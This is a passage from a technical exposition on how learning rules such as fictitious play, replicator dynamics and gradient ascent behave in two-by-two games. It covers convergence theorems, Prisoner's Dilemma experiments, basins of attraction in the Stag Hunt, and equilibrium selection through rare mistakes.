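The zero-sum equivalence also applies to games that do not look zero-sum. If Row's prize for two Heads in Matching Pennies rises from 1 to 3 and Column's stakes double, the payoffs add up to 1 in three outcomes and −1 in the fourth. Then A = 3/2, B = 1/2, C = −2 and D = 0, so V is 2, −1, −2 and 1 in the order of the table. In every comparison Column makes, the payoff difference is 4/3 of what −V would give.

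If the game has a mixed equilibrium and the players mix, the expected value of V is

V* + 4A(x − x*)(y − y*),

where V* is its value at the equilibrium. This surface has the shape of a mountain pass, with high ground towards two opposite corners of the square and low ground towards the other two. Players with a common payoff both climb. They leave the pass and keep climbing until they reach a high corner, which is a pure equilibrium. In a zero-sum game Row climbs while Column descends. Each step by one of them eventually reverses the direction that suits the other, so they circle the pass.

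Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, point out that almost every two-by-two game is of one kind or the other, since the only condition is that neither A nor C is zero. This is no longer true with more strategies. For example, a randomly drawn game with three strategies per player has probability zero of being equivalent to a zero-sum game.

### Miyasawa's theorem

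In 1961 Koichi Miyasawa proved that fictitious play converges in beliefs (its time averages) in two-by-two games. His proof relied on a particular tie-breaking rule. Monderer and Sela later gave a counterexample showing that, without such a rule, the theorem requires a game without ties. *Fictitious Play and No-Cycling Conditions* (Monderer and Sela, 1997) derives the theorem for games without ties from the equivalence just described and two older results.

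Suppose first that one player, say Row, has a dominant strategy. Row plays it in every round once Row starts best-responding, so Column's belief about Row approaches that pure strategy. Column has only one best response to that strategy, and plays it in every round once the belief is close enough. Both players' average play therefore approaches the pure equilibrium.

If neither player has a dominant strategy, |A| > |B| and |C| > |D|, so neither A nor C is zero and the game is equivalent to one built from V. Fictitious play uses payoffs only to find best responses, so it produces the same moves in both games from the same start. If AC is negative, the game built from V is zero-sum, and fictitious play converges in every zero-sum game by Julia Robinson's 1951 theorem. If AC is positive, the players have identical payoffs in the game built from V, and fictitious play converges in every such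 game by Monderer and Shapley's 1996 theorem.

These two theorems are easiest to understand in the continuous version of fictitious play, where the players' average strategies x and y follow dx/dt = BR(y) − x and dy/dt = BR(x) − y. Let g be the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone from their average strategy to the best response. If the players share a common payoff V, then V rises at exactly the rate g. V cannot exceed the largest payoff in the matrix, so g must approach zero, and the averages are an equilibrium where g is zero.

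In the zero-sum case, let m be the most Row could get against Column's average and n the least to which Column could hold Row's average. Their difference is g. As the averages move, m changes at the rate W − m and n at the rate W − n, where W is the value of V when both play their current best responses. W cancels, which leaves

dg/dt = −g.

The possible gain shrinks exponentially on this clock, which means it shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

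Learning in discrete rounds is harder to analyze and can converge more slowly. Players overshoot because each switches moves completely when the opponent's average play has only just crossed a threshold. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, studied zero-sum games with n strategies each in which Row gets 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. They showed that, under some ways of breaking ties, the error after t rounds may shrink only as fast as t^(−1/n). For n = 2, which is Matching Pennies with different stakes, the rate is 1/√t, so after 10,000 rounds the error would be on the order of 0.01, compared with 0.0001 at a rate of 1/t.

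Metrick and Polak (1994), in *Fictitious Play in 2 x 2 Games*, gave a shorter proof of Miyasawa's theorem that uses only the geometry of the best responses. The theorem does not extend to larger coordination games. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, gave examples in which the players' beliefs never settle.

Players' beliefs can also converge while the players fail to coordinate. Suppose both players get 1 for matching and −1 for mismatching. Before the first round, Row believes that Column plays strategy 1 with probability 0.7, Column believes that Row does so with probability 0.3, and each counts this belief as one round of experience. Row plays 1 and Column plays 2. The beliefs become 0.35 and 0.65, so both players switch and mismatch again. This pattern repeats forever, so both players get −1 in every round, even as their beliefs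 approach the mixed equilibrium of 1/2 along the one line that leads into this saddle point.

Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, describes the same trap and observes that it occurs only when players update simultaneously. In Brown's 1951 definition, the players update in turn. A player who switches then does so because of the opponent's latest move, so the new strategy must be better than the old one against that move. Each switch therefore follows an arrow of the preference graph. In a two-by-two game without ties, the arrows form a cycle only if it is a discoordination game. In the other three classes, the players can switch only finitely often, so both their moves and their beliefs settle on a pure equilibrium.

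### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is the method behind much of machine learning. Each player shifts probability in the direction that raises expected payoff, at a speed proportional to the slope. The slope of Row's payoff in x is just Row's advantage from strategy 1, so

dx/dt = 4A(y − y*)

dy/dt = 4C(x − x*).

These are the replicator equations without the factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y). The diagonal terms vanish as before, and λ² = 16AC. Singh, Kearns and Mansour worked out the consequences in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (2013, first presented in 2000), including those at the edges of the square, where a player has to stop because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1.

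If AC is positive, paths move away from the mixed equilibrium and end at a corner, except those that start on the line into the saddle, which end at the mixed equilibrium. Singh and colleagues omit this exception, but the omission doesn't affect their main theorem, because those paths also end at an equilibrium.

If AC is negative, paths follow ellipses around (x*, y*), and in zero-sum games the ellipses are circles. Suppose both players of Matching Pennies start with Heads for certain. Row has an incentive to play Heads more often but already plays it with probability 1, so play moves along the edge of the square while Column shifts to Tails. When Column's probability of Heads falls to 1/2, play leaves the edge and follows the circle of radius 1/2. Every path that starts outside that circle ends up on it. Replicator paths, by contrast, never merge, and one that starts near the corner loops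 close to the edges forever.

When one player has a dominant strategy, the centre of the ellipses or the saddle lies outside the square or on a side that the players cannot reach from within, and the strategies move to a corner. One theorem covers all these cases and guarantees that either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the average payoffs converge to the payoffs of one. It also holds for finite steps that shrink at a suitable rate.

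### Which predictions depend on the rule

The equilibrium remains a saddle under most changes to the learning rule. Under any smooth rule that raises Row's probability of strategy 1 whenever strategy 1 pays more and lowers it whenever it pays less, that probability does not change at y = y*, whatever x is. The diagonal terms are therefore zero again, and A and C determine the signs of the other two terms. Hofbauer proved that in games of any size, the eigenvalues at an interior equilibrium under all such rules are a positive multiple of those for replicator dynamics. A positive eigenvalue therefore stays positive, and the learners still move away from the equilibrium.

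The same argument does not settle whether a centre is stable, because a multiple of an imaginary number is still imaginary and the outcome depends on smaller terms. Hofbauer shows that paths converge to the mixed equilibrium of a zero-sum game in a version due to the biologist John Maynard Smith, which divides growth rates by the average payoff. With other multipliers, he finds that they move out to the edges. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the mixed equilibrium of a discoordination game becomes stable if players observe two or more others before copying, instead of one.

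Noise also stabilises a centre. Hofbauer and Hopkins study players whose averages move towards a best response blurred by random errors of size ε. Each average now tends to fall back towards its target, which puts −1 on the diagonal. When the errors take the common logit form, the eigenvalues become −1 ± λ/ε, where λ is the eigenvalue formula for replicator dynamics, evaluated at the slightly shifted equilibrium. In Matching Pennies they are −1 ± i/ε, so the learners spiral inwards whatever the size of the errors. In the Stag Hunt one eigenvalue is positive as long as ε is small, so the equilibrium remains a saddle. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that a mixed equilibrium is stable under every form of such noise only if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

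Pangallo and colleagues collect the results for other rules, and these follow the same division. Weighted fictitious play, in which recent rounds count for more, converges to an equilibrium in every class except discoordination games. Players who choose a best response each round always reach the equilibrium of a dominance-solvable game and always cycle in a discoordination game. In coordination and anticoordination games, they either reach a pure equilibrium or jump back and forth between the two outcomes that are not equilibria, depending on where they start.

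Players may not need to know the game to settle on a pure outcome. *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm* (Posch, 1994) analyses players who observe only their own actions and payoffs, and proves that they settle on a pure outcome if the game has at least one strict equilibrium. Under rules of this kind, that outcome is not always an equilibrium. Pangallo and colleagues find that players who give too little weight to the payoffs of unused strategies can settle on mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and on a pure outcome even in a discoordination game.

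| Class | Mixed equilibrium | Holds under most rules | Depends on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-solvable | none | play reaches the one pure equilibrium | whether players who ignore unused strategies can get stuck elsewhere |
| Coordination (AC > 0) | saddle | play leaves the mixed equilibrium and ends at (1,1) or (2,2) | which of the two it reaches, and from which starts |
| Anticoordination (AC > 0) | saddle, if Row and Column learn separately | play leaves the mixed equilibrium and ends at (1,2) or (2,1) | which of the two it reaches, and from which starts |
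| Discoordination (AC < 0) | centre under replicator dynamics and gradient ascent | play turns around the mixed equilibrium | whether it circles, spirals in or spirals out, and whether its averages converge |

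## Dominance-solvable games: one pure equilibrium

The advantage of a dominant strategy can vary with the opponent's play, but it never falls below the smaller of two payoff differences. Because the advantage never disappears, learning in a dominance-solvable game ends at the one pure equilibrium under all four learning rules.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating if the opponent defects and 2 more if the opponent cooperates. Under replicator dynamics, the log odds of cooperating therefore fall at a rate between 1 and 2, whatever the opponent does. After 5 units of time, the odds have shrunk by a factor of at least e⁵, or about 148. Under exponential weights with a step size of 0.5, each round multiplies the odds by a number between 0.37 and 0.61. A player who starts out cooperating with probability 0.9 therefore drops below 0.1 within nine rounds.

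If only Row has a dominant strategy, Column adjusts once Row's dominated strategy has become rare, as in the proof of Miyasawa's theorem. Best-response dynamics reach equilibrium by the third round, because Row plays the dominant strategy from the second round and Column plays the best response to it from the third.

The argument needs only weak assumptions about the learning rule, so it applies to whole families of rules. Nachbar, in *"Evolutionary" selection dynamics in games* (1990), called it easy to show that dominance-solvable games converge under every process in a class that includes replicator dynamics. Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, surveyed the results for monotone dynamics, in which better-paid strategies grow faster. Cabrales (2000), in *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, added random shocks that never die down and found that repeated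 deletion of dominated strategies still predicts which strategies disappear. Milgrom and Roberts (1991), in *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games*, showed that players who eventually stop allowing for moves their opponents gave up long ago end up using only strategies that survive repeated deletion. In a dominance-solvable two-by-two game, that leaves one outcome.

A player without regret also ends up playing the equilibrium action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each round of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by at least 1 compared with defecting against the same move. A player whose average regret is 0.05 has therefore cooperated in at most 5 per cent of rounds. This calculation takes the opponent's moves as given, which is a problem when the opponent is a person who reacts to what the player does.

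Players don't have to care about average payoffs to prefer defecting, either. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang, 2026) studies players who rate a strategy by some measure of risk, such as the average of its worst outcomes. Under standard measures of this kind, a strategy that pays at least as much as another in every case is never rated lower, and adding a fixed amount to every payoff raises the rating by that amount. Defecting pays at least 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so these players rate it at least 1 higher. Players who ignore the payoffs of strategies they did not use are an exception and can go on cooperating.

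### When only one player has a dominant strategy

If only one player has a dominant strategy, the other may at first move away from the equilibrium. An example is the earlier game in which Row has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Column those of Matching Pennies, whose equilibrium is (2,1). Suppose Row starts by playing strategy 1 with probability 0.9, Column starts at 0.5, and both use exponential weights with a step size of 0.5. Each round lowers Row's log odds by (1 + y)/2 and changes Column's by 1 − 2x.

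| Rounds completed | x (Row plays 1) | y (Column plays 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

Column's probability of playing strategy 1 must end at 1, but it drops from 0.50 to 0.13 over the first four rounds because strategy 2 gives Column a higher payoff while Row plays strategy 1 more than half the time. Play moves through the preference graph from (1,1) to (1,2), (2,2) and then (2,1), instead of following the single arrow from (1,1) to (2,1).

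Row's log odds start at 2.2, a probability of 0.9, and fall by at least 0.5 a round. They are therefore below zero after at most five rounds, and from then on Column moves towards the equilibrium. If Row starts at a probability of 0.99 instead, this takes at most ten rounds.

Fictitious play can produce the same detour when a player starts with a strong, wrong belief. Suppose Column initially believes that Row plays strategy 1 with probability 0.9 and counts this belief as ten rounds of experience. Row plays strategy 2 in every round, so after t rounds Column believes Row plays strategy 1 with probability 9/(10 + t). Column plays strategy 2 for the first eight rounds and loses all eight, is indifferent in the ninth, and plays strategy 1 from the tenth.

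Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic*, proved that if a − c and b − d have the same sign in a symmetric game, the strategies themselves converge to the pure equilibrium at an exponential rate under exponential weights, for any fixed step size. The proof uses the fact that each player's odds of choosing the dominant action always rise, because that action always has the higher payoff. Even a large step can't overshoot the equilibrium, because the equilibrium is at a corner of the square of possible strategies.

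The theorem requires that neither player start with a pure strategy, because the learning rule updates probabilities by multiplication, which leaves a probability of zero at zero. If Row starts the Prisoner's Dilemma certain to cooperate and Column starts with some chance of defecting, Column learns to defect while Row cooperates forever.

In a symmetric game either both players have a dominant strategy or neither does, so the theorem does not cover games like the one in the table, where only Row has one. The same reasoning still applies. Row's odds of playing the dominated strategy shrink by at least a fixed factor each round, whatever Column does. After finitely many rounds, the payoff advantage of Column's best response to Row's dominant strategy stays above a fixed positive amount, and Column's odds of playing that response then grow by at least a fixed factor each round.

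### Ties

The four classes exclude ties between two payoffs that a player compares. Such a tie always means weak dominance or complete indifference. If a = c, Row's advantage from strategy 1 is (b − d)(1 − y), which has the same sign for every y below 1. Row then has a weakly dominant strategy, which is never worse than the other and usually better. If b = d as well, Row's two strategies always give Row the same payoff. Ties have probability zero when payoffs come from a continuous distribution, but as Moon points out, payoffs in many applications come from a discrete set such as the whole numbers.

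Weak dominance pushes learners less reliably because the push can fade. Suppose each player gets 1 if at least one of them plays strategy 1, and 0 if neither does. Strategy 1 is weakly dominant for both, and replicator dynamics are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

Dividing the first equation by x and the second by y gives the same expression, (1 − x)(1 − y), so the ratio x/y never changes. If Row starts at 0.6 and Column at 0.3, Row's probability approaches 1 and Column's approaches 0.5. The end point is an equilibrium, since Column gains nothing by playing strategy 1 more often once Row is certain to play it. If both start at the same point, both approach 1, but the gap shrinks only in inverse proportion to time.

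Wang and colleagues prove matching results for exponential weights in symmetric games with a = c, again for any step size. If b < d, play converges to (2,2) exponentially fast, because strategy 2 has its largest advantage against an opponent who also plays it. If b > d, the advantage of strategy 1 disappears as the opponent adopts it. Players who start with the same strategy converge to (1,1), though not necessarily at an exponential rate. Players who start with different strategies converge to some equilibrium, and in some examples one of them ends up playing a mixed strategy. Weak dominance was also the harder case for Nachbar, whose proof of convergence there requires the game to be "small".

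Fictitious play can fail to converge to equilibrium when a player is completely indifferent between strategies. *A 2×2 Game without the Fictitious Play Property* (Monderer and Sela, 1996) gives the counterexample that limits Miyasawa's theorem to games without ties. It uses Brown's original definition of fictitious play, with arbitrary first moves and no tie-breaking rule. Monderer and Sela later explained that one player in their game has identical strategies, and that the continuous version of fictitious play fails there too.

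The averages can fail to converge in a simple game of this type. Row gets 0 whatever happens, and Column gets 1 for matching Row and 0 for mismatching. Every move is a best response for Row, so Row may play strategy 1 once, strategy 2 twice, strategy 1 four times, strategy 2 eight times, and so on. Row's share of strategy 1, x, then swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Column keeps switching to match the strategy Row has played most, but always late. At the end of a long block of strategy 1, Row's share is close to 2/3 and Column's is close to 5/9, but equilibrium at x = 2/3 would require Column to play strategy 1 every time. The averages pass through x = 1/2, where any mixture by Column is an equilibrium, but they never stay there.

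Ordinary tie-breaking rules prevent this. If Row always picks the first of two equally good strategies, Row's share converges to 1 and Column's follows. If Row tosses a fair coin, Row's share converges to 1/2, and every pair of strategies with x = 1/2 is an equilibrium. When a player has a weakly dominant strategy, Liang and colleagues prove that fictitious play converges if the player breaks ties in its favour.

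### The Prisoner's Dilemma with people

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the obvious test of these predictions, and people's behavior only partly matches them. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) say it is commonly observed that some subjects cooperate even when they play only once. When the game lasted several rounds, the evidence long looked contradictory, because people defected earlier as they gained experience in some experiments and later in others. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to resolve this by reanalysing earlier data and running a new experiment.

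Embrey and colleagues' earlier data covered 340 subjects from five experiments. In their new experiment, students at New York University played 20 or 30 repeated games of four or eight rounds each. They kept the same partner throughout a game and were randomly rematched between games. The payoffs came in an easy and a difficult version. With payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, the gain from defecting on a cooperator was 1 in the easy version and 2.5 in the difficult one, and the loss from cooperating with a defector was 1.42 and 2.83, respectively.

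A natural objection is that eight rounds with one partner are not the Prisoner's Dilemma played eight times but a different, much larger game. Even with two rounds each player has eight plans, made up of a first move and a reply to each of the partner's two possible first moves. It is enough to consider two plans for the eight-round game. One is to defect always, and the other, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until someone defects and to defect from then on. With the payoffs used here for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the totals over eight rounds are:

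| | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays grim trigger | 24, 24 | 7, 12 |
| Row always defects | 12, 7 | 8, 8 |

This is a coordination game, so repetition has moved the Prisoner's Dilemma into another class, at least for players who consider only these two plans. A player should choose grim trigger if the partner does so with probability above 1/13. Embrey and colleagues calculated the same kind of threshold for their own payoffs. With gain g, loss ℓ and H rounds, it is ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g). The higher the threshold, the more confidence a player needs in the partner before cooperating makes sense.

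| Payoffs | Rounds | Threshold | Cooperation in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 0.85 | fell quickly to about 20 per cent |
| Difficult | 8 | 0.39 | mostly 40 to 60 per cent |
| Easy | 4 | 0.42 | mostly 40 to 60 per cent |
| Easy | 8 | 0.19 | rose to nearly 90 per cent |

The two middle versions have nearly equal thresholds and produced statistically indistinguishable first-round cooperation, although one game lasted eight rounds and the other four. The eight-round game should have produced more cooperation if people cooperate more in longer games mainly because they have trouble reasoning back from the last round, as many researchers had assumed.

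The prediction applies to the stage game, a single round played on its own, so first-round cooperation near 90 per cent does not refute it. Defecting dominates only if the opponent's move stays the same, and defecting in round one changes what the opponent does in the other seven. Only the last round comes close to a stage game, and cooperation there was infrequent in all four versions, especially after the first ten games. In the earlier experiments with games of only two rounds, even first-round cooperation was close to zero.

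The last round isn't a perfect substitute for a single game between strangers, because the players arrive with a history. They might defect at the end because they expect their partner to, rather than because no rounds remain. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments designed to separate these explanations, and both found that people cooperate mainly for strategic reasons, with later rounds in mind. In Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel's *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, subjects also expected behaviour to develop differently depending on whether the game had a known last round, which suggests that they saw the two kinds of game as different.

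Defection then spreads backwards from the end. If a partner is going to defect from round seven, a player does better by defecting from round six. In every experiment with eight or more rounds, fewer than half of subjects' choice sequences in the first repeated game fitted a threshold strategy, which means cooperating up to a planned round unless someone defects earlier. By the last game, more than 75 per cent did in all but one version. In the easy eight-round version, among pairs who got past the first round without a defection, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier with every ten games. But subjects were also learning to use threshold strategies, which reduced early defections. These opposing effects explain why earlier studies seemed to disagree.

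Thirty games are too few to show the long-run outcome, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated many more games. The simulated players learn as before, but about plans for the whole repeated game instead of single moves. They form beliefs about which plan their partners use and choose a good response, with some error. Fictitious play is a special case of how they update those beliefs. After 1,000 games, first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round version was still above 80 per cent, though slowly declining. In the other three versions, it fell below 10 per cent with little experience. When the researchers gave the learners from the easy eight-round version the difficult payoffs and changed nothing else, cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 games.

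## Coordination games: which of two equilibria learners reach

Learners who leave the saddle of a coordination game can end at either of its two pure equilibria. Similarly, Embrey and colleagues' subjects came to cooperate in one version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and to defect in another. Predicting which equilibrium players reach requires knowing where they start, how they learn and where the threshold lies.

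### Basins of attraction

In the Stag Hunt, a hunter does better by hunting stag when the other hunts stag with probability above 3/4. If both hunters start above this threshold, each gives the other a reason to hunt stag more often, and they end at (1,1). If both start below it, they end at (2,2). These two regions cover 1/16 and 9/16 of the unit square of starting probabilities. From any start inside them, every learning rule introduced earlier leads to the same equilibrium.

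In the remaining 6/16 of starting points, one hunter starts above the threshold and the other below. Suppose Row starts above and Column below. Column hunts stag too rarely to make stag worthwhile for Row, so Row drifts towards hare. Row hunts stag often enough that Column drifts towards stag. Both end up hunting stag if Column rises past 3/4 before Row falls below it, and hare if Row falls first. The learning rule determines how fast each hunter moves, and therefore where the border between the two basins of attraction lies.

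| Rule | Border where one starts high and the other low | Starts that end at stag | Starts that end at hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-response dynamics | none; the hunters swap strategies forever | 6.25% | 56.25% |
| Fictitious play (continuous version) | straight line from (3/4, 3/4) to (1, 2/3), and its mirror image | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| Gradient ascent | x + y = 3/2 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Replicator dynamics | x³(1 − x) = y³(1 − y), with x ≠ y | 16.1% | 83.9% |

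The last border runs from the corner (1,2) through the saddle to the corner (2,1). Along it, the conserved quantity C·F(x) − A·G(y) has the same value as at the saddle. If Row starts at 0.95 and Column at 0.5, replicator dynamics lead to stag, but gradient ascent and fictitious play lead to hare. Replicator dynamics differ because the factor x(1 − x) makes a nearly certain Row slow to change, which gives Column time to move toward stag.

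Exponential weights behaves much like replicator dynamics when the step size is small. Wang and colleagues prove that players who start on the same side of the threshold approach a pure equilibrium exponentially fast, whatever the step size. If players start on opposite sides, the theorem guarantees convergence to one of the three equilibria when the step size is below 8/(|a − c| + |b − d|), a bound that equals 2 in the Stag Hunt.

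### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of comparing equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives both players more. In the Stag Hunt, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 3 each, so (stag, stag) is payoff-dominant.

Risk dominance compares two equilibria by the product of what Row and Column would each lose by deviating alone. At (1,1) the product is (a − c)(e − g) = 1 × 1 = 1, and at (2,2) it is (d − b)(h − f) = 3 × 3 = 9. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, so here it is (hare, hare). A quicker test in a symmetric game is to find the best response to an opponent who chooses each strategy with probability 1/2. Stag then yields 2 on average and hare yields 3, so hare is the best response.

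In terms of the four payoff combinations A, B, C and D, (1,1) is risk-dominant if B/A + D/C is positive, or equivalently if x* + y* < 1. In a symmetric game, only the sign of B matters. The risk-dominant equilibrium is also at the higher of the two peaks of the mountain-pass surface V.

Theorists long expected people to coordinate on the payoff-dominant equilibrium. *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2021) gives two games, and this expectation is more plausible in the first than in the second. In both, two stag hunters get 1 each, two hare hunters get 0 each, and a hare hunter who meets a stag hunter gets −1. A stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets −1 in the first game and −100 in the second. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only if the other player hunts stag with a probability above 1/3 in the first game and above 0.98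 in the second.

### Selection by rare mistakes

Without noise, a population's starting point determines which equilibrium it reaches, and it then stays there. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added mutations, which are small random changes of strategy that never stop. Mutations eventually cause the population to leave whichever equilibrium it is in, so the paper examines how much of the time it spends at each.

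In a group of ten hunters, each is equally likely to meet any of the other nine. From time to time a hunter reconsiders and picks the best response to what the other nine are doing. Hunting stag is best if more than 3/4 of the nine hunt stag, which means at least seven.

If everyone is hunting stag and two hunters switch to hare by mistake, each remaining stag hunter still sees seven others hunting stag, and the two who erred see eight, so everyone returns to stag. After three mistakes, a stag hunter sees only six others hunting stag and wants to switch, while a hare hunter sees seven and wants to switch back. Whoever revises first determines where the population ends up, so three mistakes can be enough to move everyone to hare. To move from hare to stag, the population has to reach the same state of seven stag hunters and three hare hunters, which takes seven mistakes.

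If each of the ten hunters errs once in 100 choices, three or more err in the same period about once in 8,800 periods, and seven or more about once in 860 billion. The population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare, and the share of time it does so approaches one as mistakes become rarer. Mailath and colleagues showed that the long-run equilibrium in symmetric two-by-two games is the risk-dominant one. In the same year, Peyton Young found the same for two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, whose members respond to a sample of recent encounters.

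The number of mistakes needed to switch equilibria grows with the population. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) shows that N players move to the risk-dominant strategy when (N − 1)q of them, rounded up, err at once, where q is the share of the others who must play that strategy before a player adopts it. If each player errs with probability ε, the expected wait is of the order of 1/ε raised to that number. In the Stag Hunt q is 1/4, so 100 hunters would need 25 simultaneous mistakes, which would practically never happen if one choice in 100 were a mistake. Mailath and colleagues gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient but which independent mistakes by its users are very unlikely to dislodge.

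Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) showed that how long a population takes to move from one equilibrium to the other depends on who meets whom. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle and each plays only with the two next to them. A stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour sees stag half the time, which is below the 3/4 needed to make stag the better choice, and so switches to hare. Two adjacent hare hunters keep hunting hare because each has the other as a neighbour, and hare hunting spreads from them in both directions until everyone in the circle does it. A single mistake can start this if a neighbour revises before the hunter who erred does.

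| Population | Mistakes needed to leave stag | Mistakes needed to leave hare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hunters, all meet all | 3 | 7 |
| 100 hunters, all meet all | 25 | 75 |
| 100 hunters in a circle, two neighbours each | 1 | at least 50 |

In the circle, two neighbours make mistakes in the same period about once in 100 periods, and the spread then needs no further mistakes. The number of mistakes needed to start it does not depend on the population's size. Ellison concluded that history largely determines the outcome when a large population mixes uniformly, while evolutionary forces may determine it when people interact with a few neighbours.

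Another objection, from Bergin and Lipman, is that people may make mistakes more often in situations they dislike. Suppose hare hunters err with probability ε and stag hunters only with probability ε³. A population of ten then leaves stag with probability of order ε⁹ and hare with probability of order ε⁷, so the long-run equilibrium is stag. This requires a very large difference between the two error rates. If ε is 1 in 100, stag hunters err once in a million choices. If they were only ten times as careful as hare hunters, the prediction would still be hare as mistakes become rare.

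Kim and Wong found that adding a strictly dominated strategy can also reverse the result. No one would choose the new strategy deliberately, but its payoffs are set so that one person playing it by mistake makes the payoff-dominant strategy the best response, and everybody then leaves the risk-dominant equilibrium. Weidenholzer reviews replies that again use local interaction to answer both objections. In a large enough circle, the risk-dominant strategy still spreads from a small cluster, and the number of mistakes needed to dislodge it grows with the population.

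The learning rule affects the result more than these replies suggest. Robson and Vega-Redondo studied players who meet at random and copy successful strategies instead of calculating best responses. In a population of hare hunters, two people who try stag and happen to meet get 4 each, more than anyone else, so others copy them. In the long run, the population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium. People who can move may also do better than people who can't, because in models with several locations, hunters leave places where others hunt hare and gather where others hunt stag.

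### Missing each other in every round

Players who use fictitious play can make different choices in every round while their beliefs converge, as in the earlier example. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps raised this objection in 1993 with a game that pays each player 1 if both make the same choice and 0 otherwise. Players who prefer different equilibria can also fail to match in every round while their beliefs converge.

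Suppose Row gets 2 and Column gets 1 if both play strategy 1, Row gets 1 and Column gets 2 if both play strategy 2, and both get 0 otherwise. Row should play strategy 1 if Column does so with probability above 1/3. Column should play strategy 1 if Row does so with probability above 2/3. Before the first round, each player believes that the other plays strategy 1 with probability 1/2 and counts this belief as one round of experience.

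| Round | Row's belief that Column plays 1 | Row plays | Column's belief that Row plays 1 | Column plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.625 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.58 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 2 | 0.69 | 1 |

From round 3 on, the players repeat a cycle of two rounds at (1,2) and one at (2,1). Their beliefs approach the mixed equilibrium, 1/3 and 2/3, but both players get zero in every round. At the mixed equilibrium each would average 2/3. Row could guarantee that average, whatever Column did, by randomizing in each round and playing strategy 1 with probability 1/3.

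The players can mismatch forever only if the payoffs make x* + y* exactly 1. If they mismatch in every round, Column plays strategy 2 exactly when Row plays strategy 1, so their frequencies of strategy 1 add up to 1. Their beliefs must also converge to the mixed equilibrium (x*, y*), so x* + y* must equal 1 too. Sela and Herreiner's *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (1997) uses this argument to prove that fictitious players almost surely coordinate in almost every two-by-two coordination game. The exceptions are the games in which neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. In the Stag Hunt, x* + y* is 3/2, so the players cannot mismatch forever. For example, if Row initially believes that Column hunts stag with probability 0.9, Column believes that Row does so with probability 0.6, and each initial belief counts as one round of observation, they mismatch twice and then both hunt hare forever.

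Even in the exceptional games, randomness usually leads the players to coordinate. In the game that pays 1 or 0, suppose Row starts with one imagined round in which Column played strategy 1, and Column starts with one in which Row played strategy 2. They mismatch in the first round, which leaves both indifferent. If each then tosses a fair coin, they coordinate with probability 1/2 and stay coordinated. If they mismatch, both are indifferent again two rounds later. The chance that they have still not coordinated after 20 rounds is 1 in 1,024.

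Sela and Herreiner also claim that players always escape in this way if their payoffs and beliefs are rational numbers. The table is a counterexample, because all its numbers are rational but neither player is ever indifferent. The claim is correct if the initial belief consists of whole rounds, because the frequencies then reach the threshold exactly.

A single mistake also breaks the pattern. Suppose Row means to play strategy 1 in round 3 of the table but plays strategy 2. The players still mismatch in round 4, but both play strategy 2 from round 5 on. Foster and Young describe more systematic noise, in which each player responds to a random sample of the last m rounds. If the sample contains at most half of those rounds, the players reach a pure equilibrium with probability one. Once they have played it m times in a row, every sample contains only that equilibrium, so they never leave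 it.

Limiting the players' memory without adding noise makes matters worse. Sela and Herreiner prove that for any length of memory there are coordination games in which players who remember only that many rounds may never coordinate. Suppose Row gets 3 at (1,1) and 1 at (2,2), Column gets the reverse, and both remember three rounds. Row plays strategy 1 if Column played it at least once in those rounds, while Column plays strategy 1 only if Row played it in all three. They can then play (1,2) three times and (2,1) once, and repeat this cycle forever. The same cycle occurs if the 3s are changed to 3.1, so it doesn't depend on those exact payoffs.

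### Stag hunts in the laboratory

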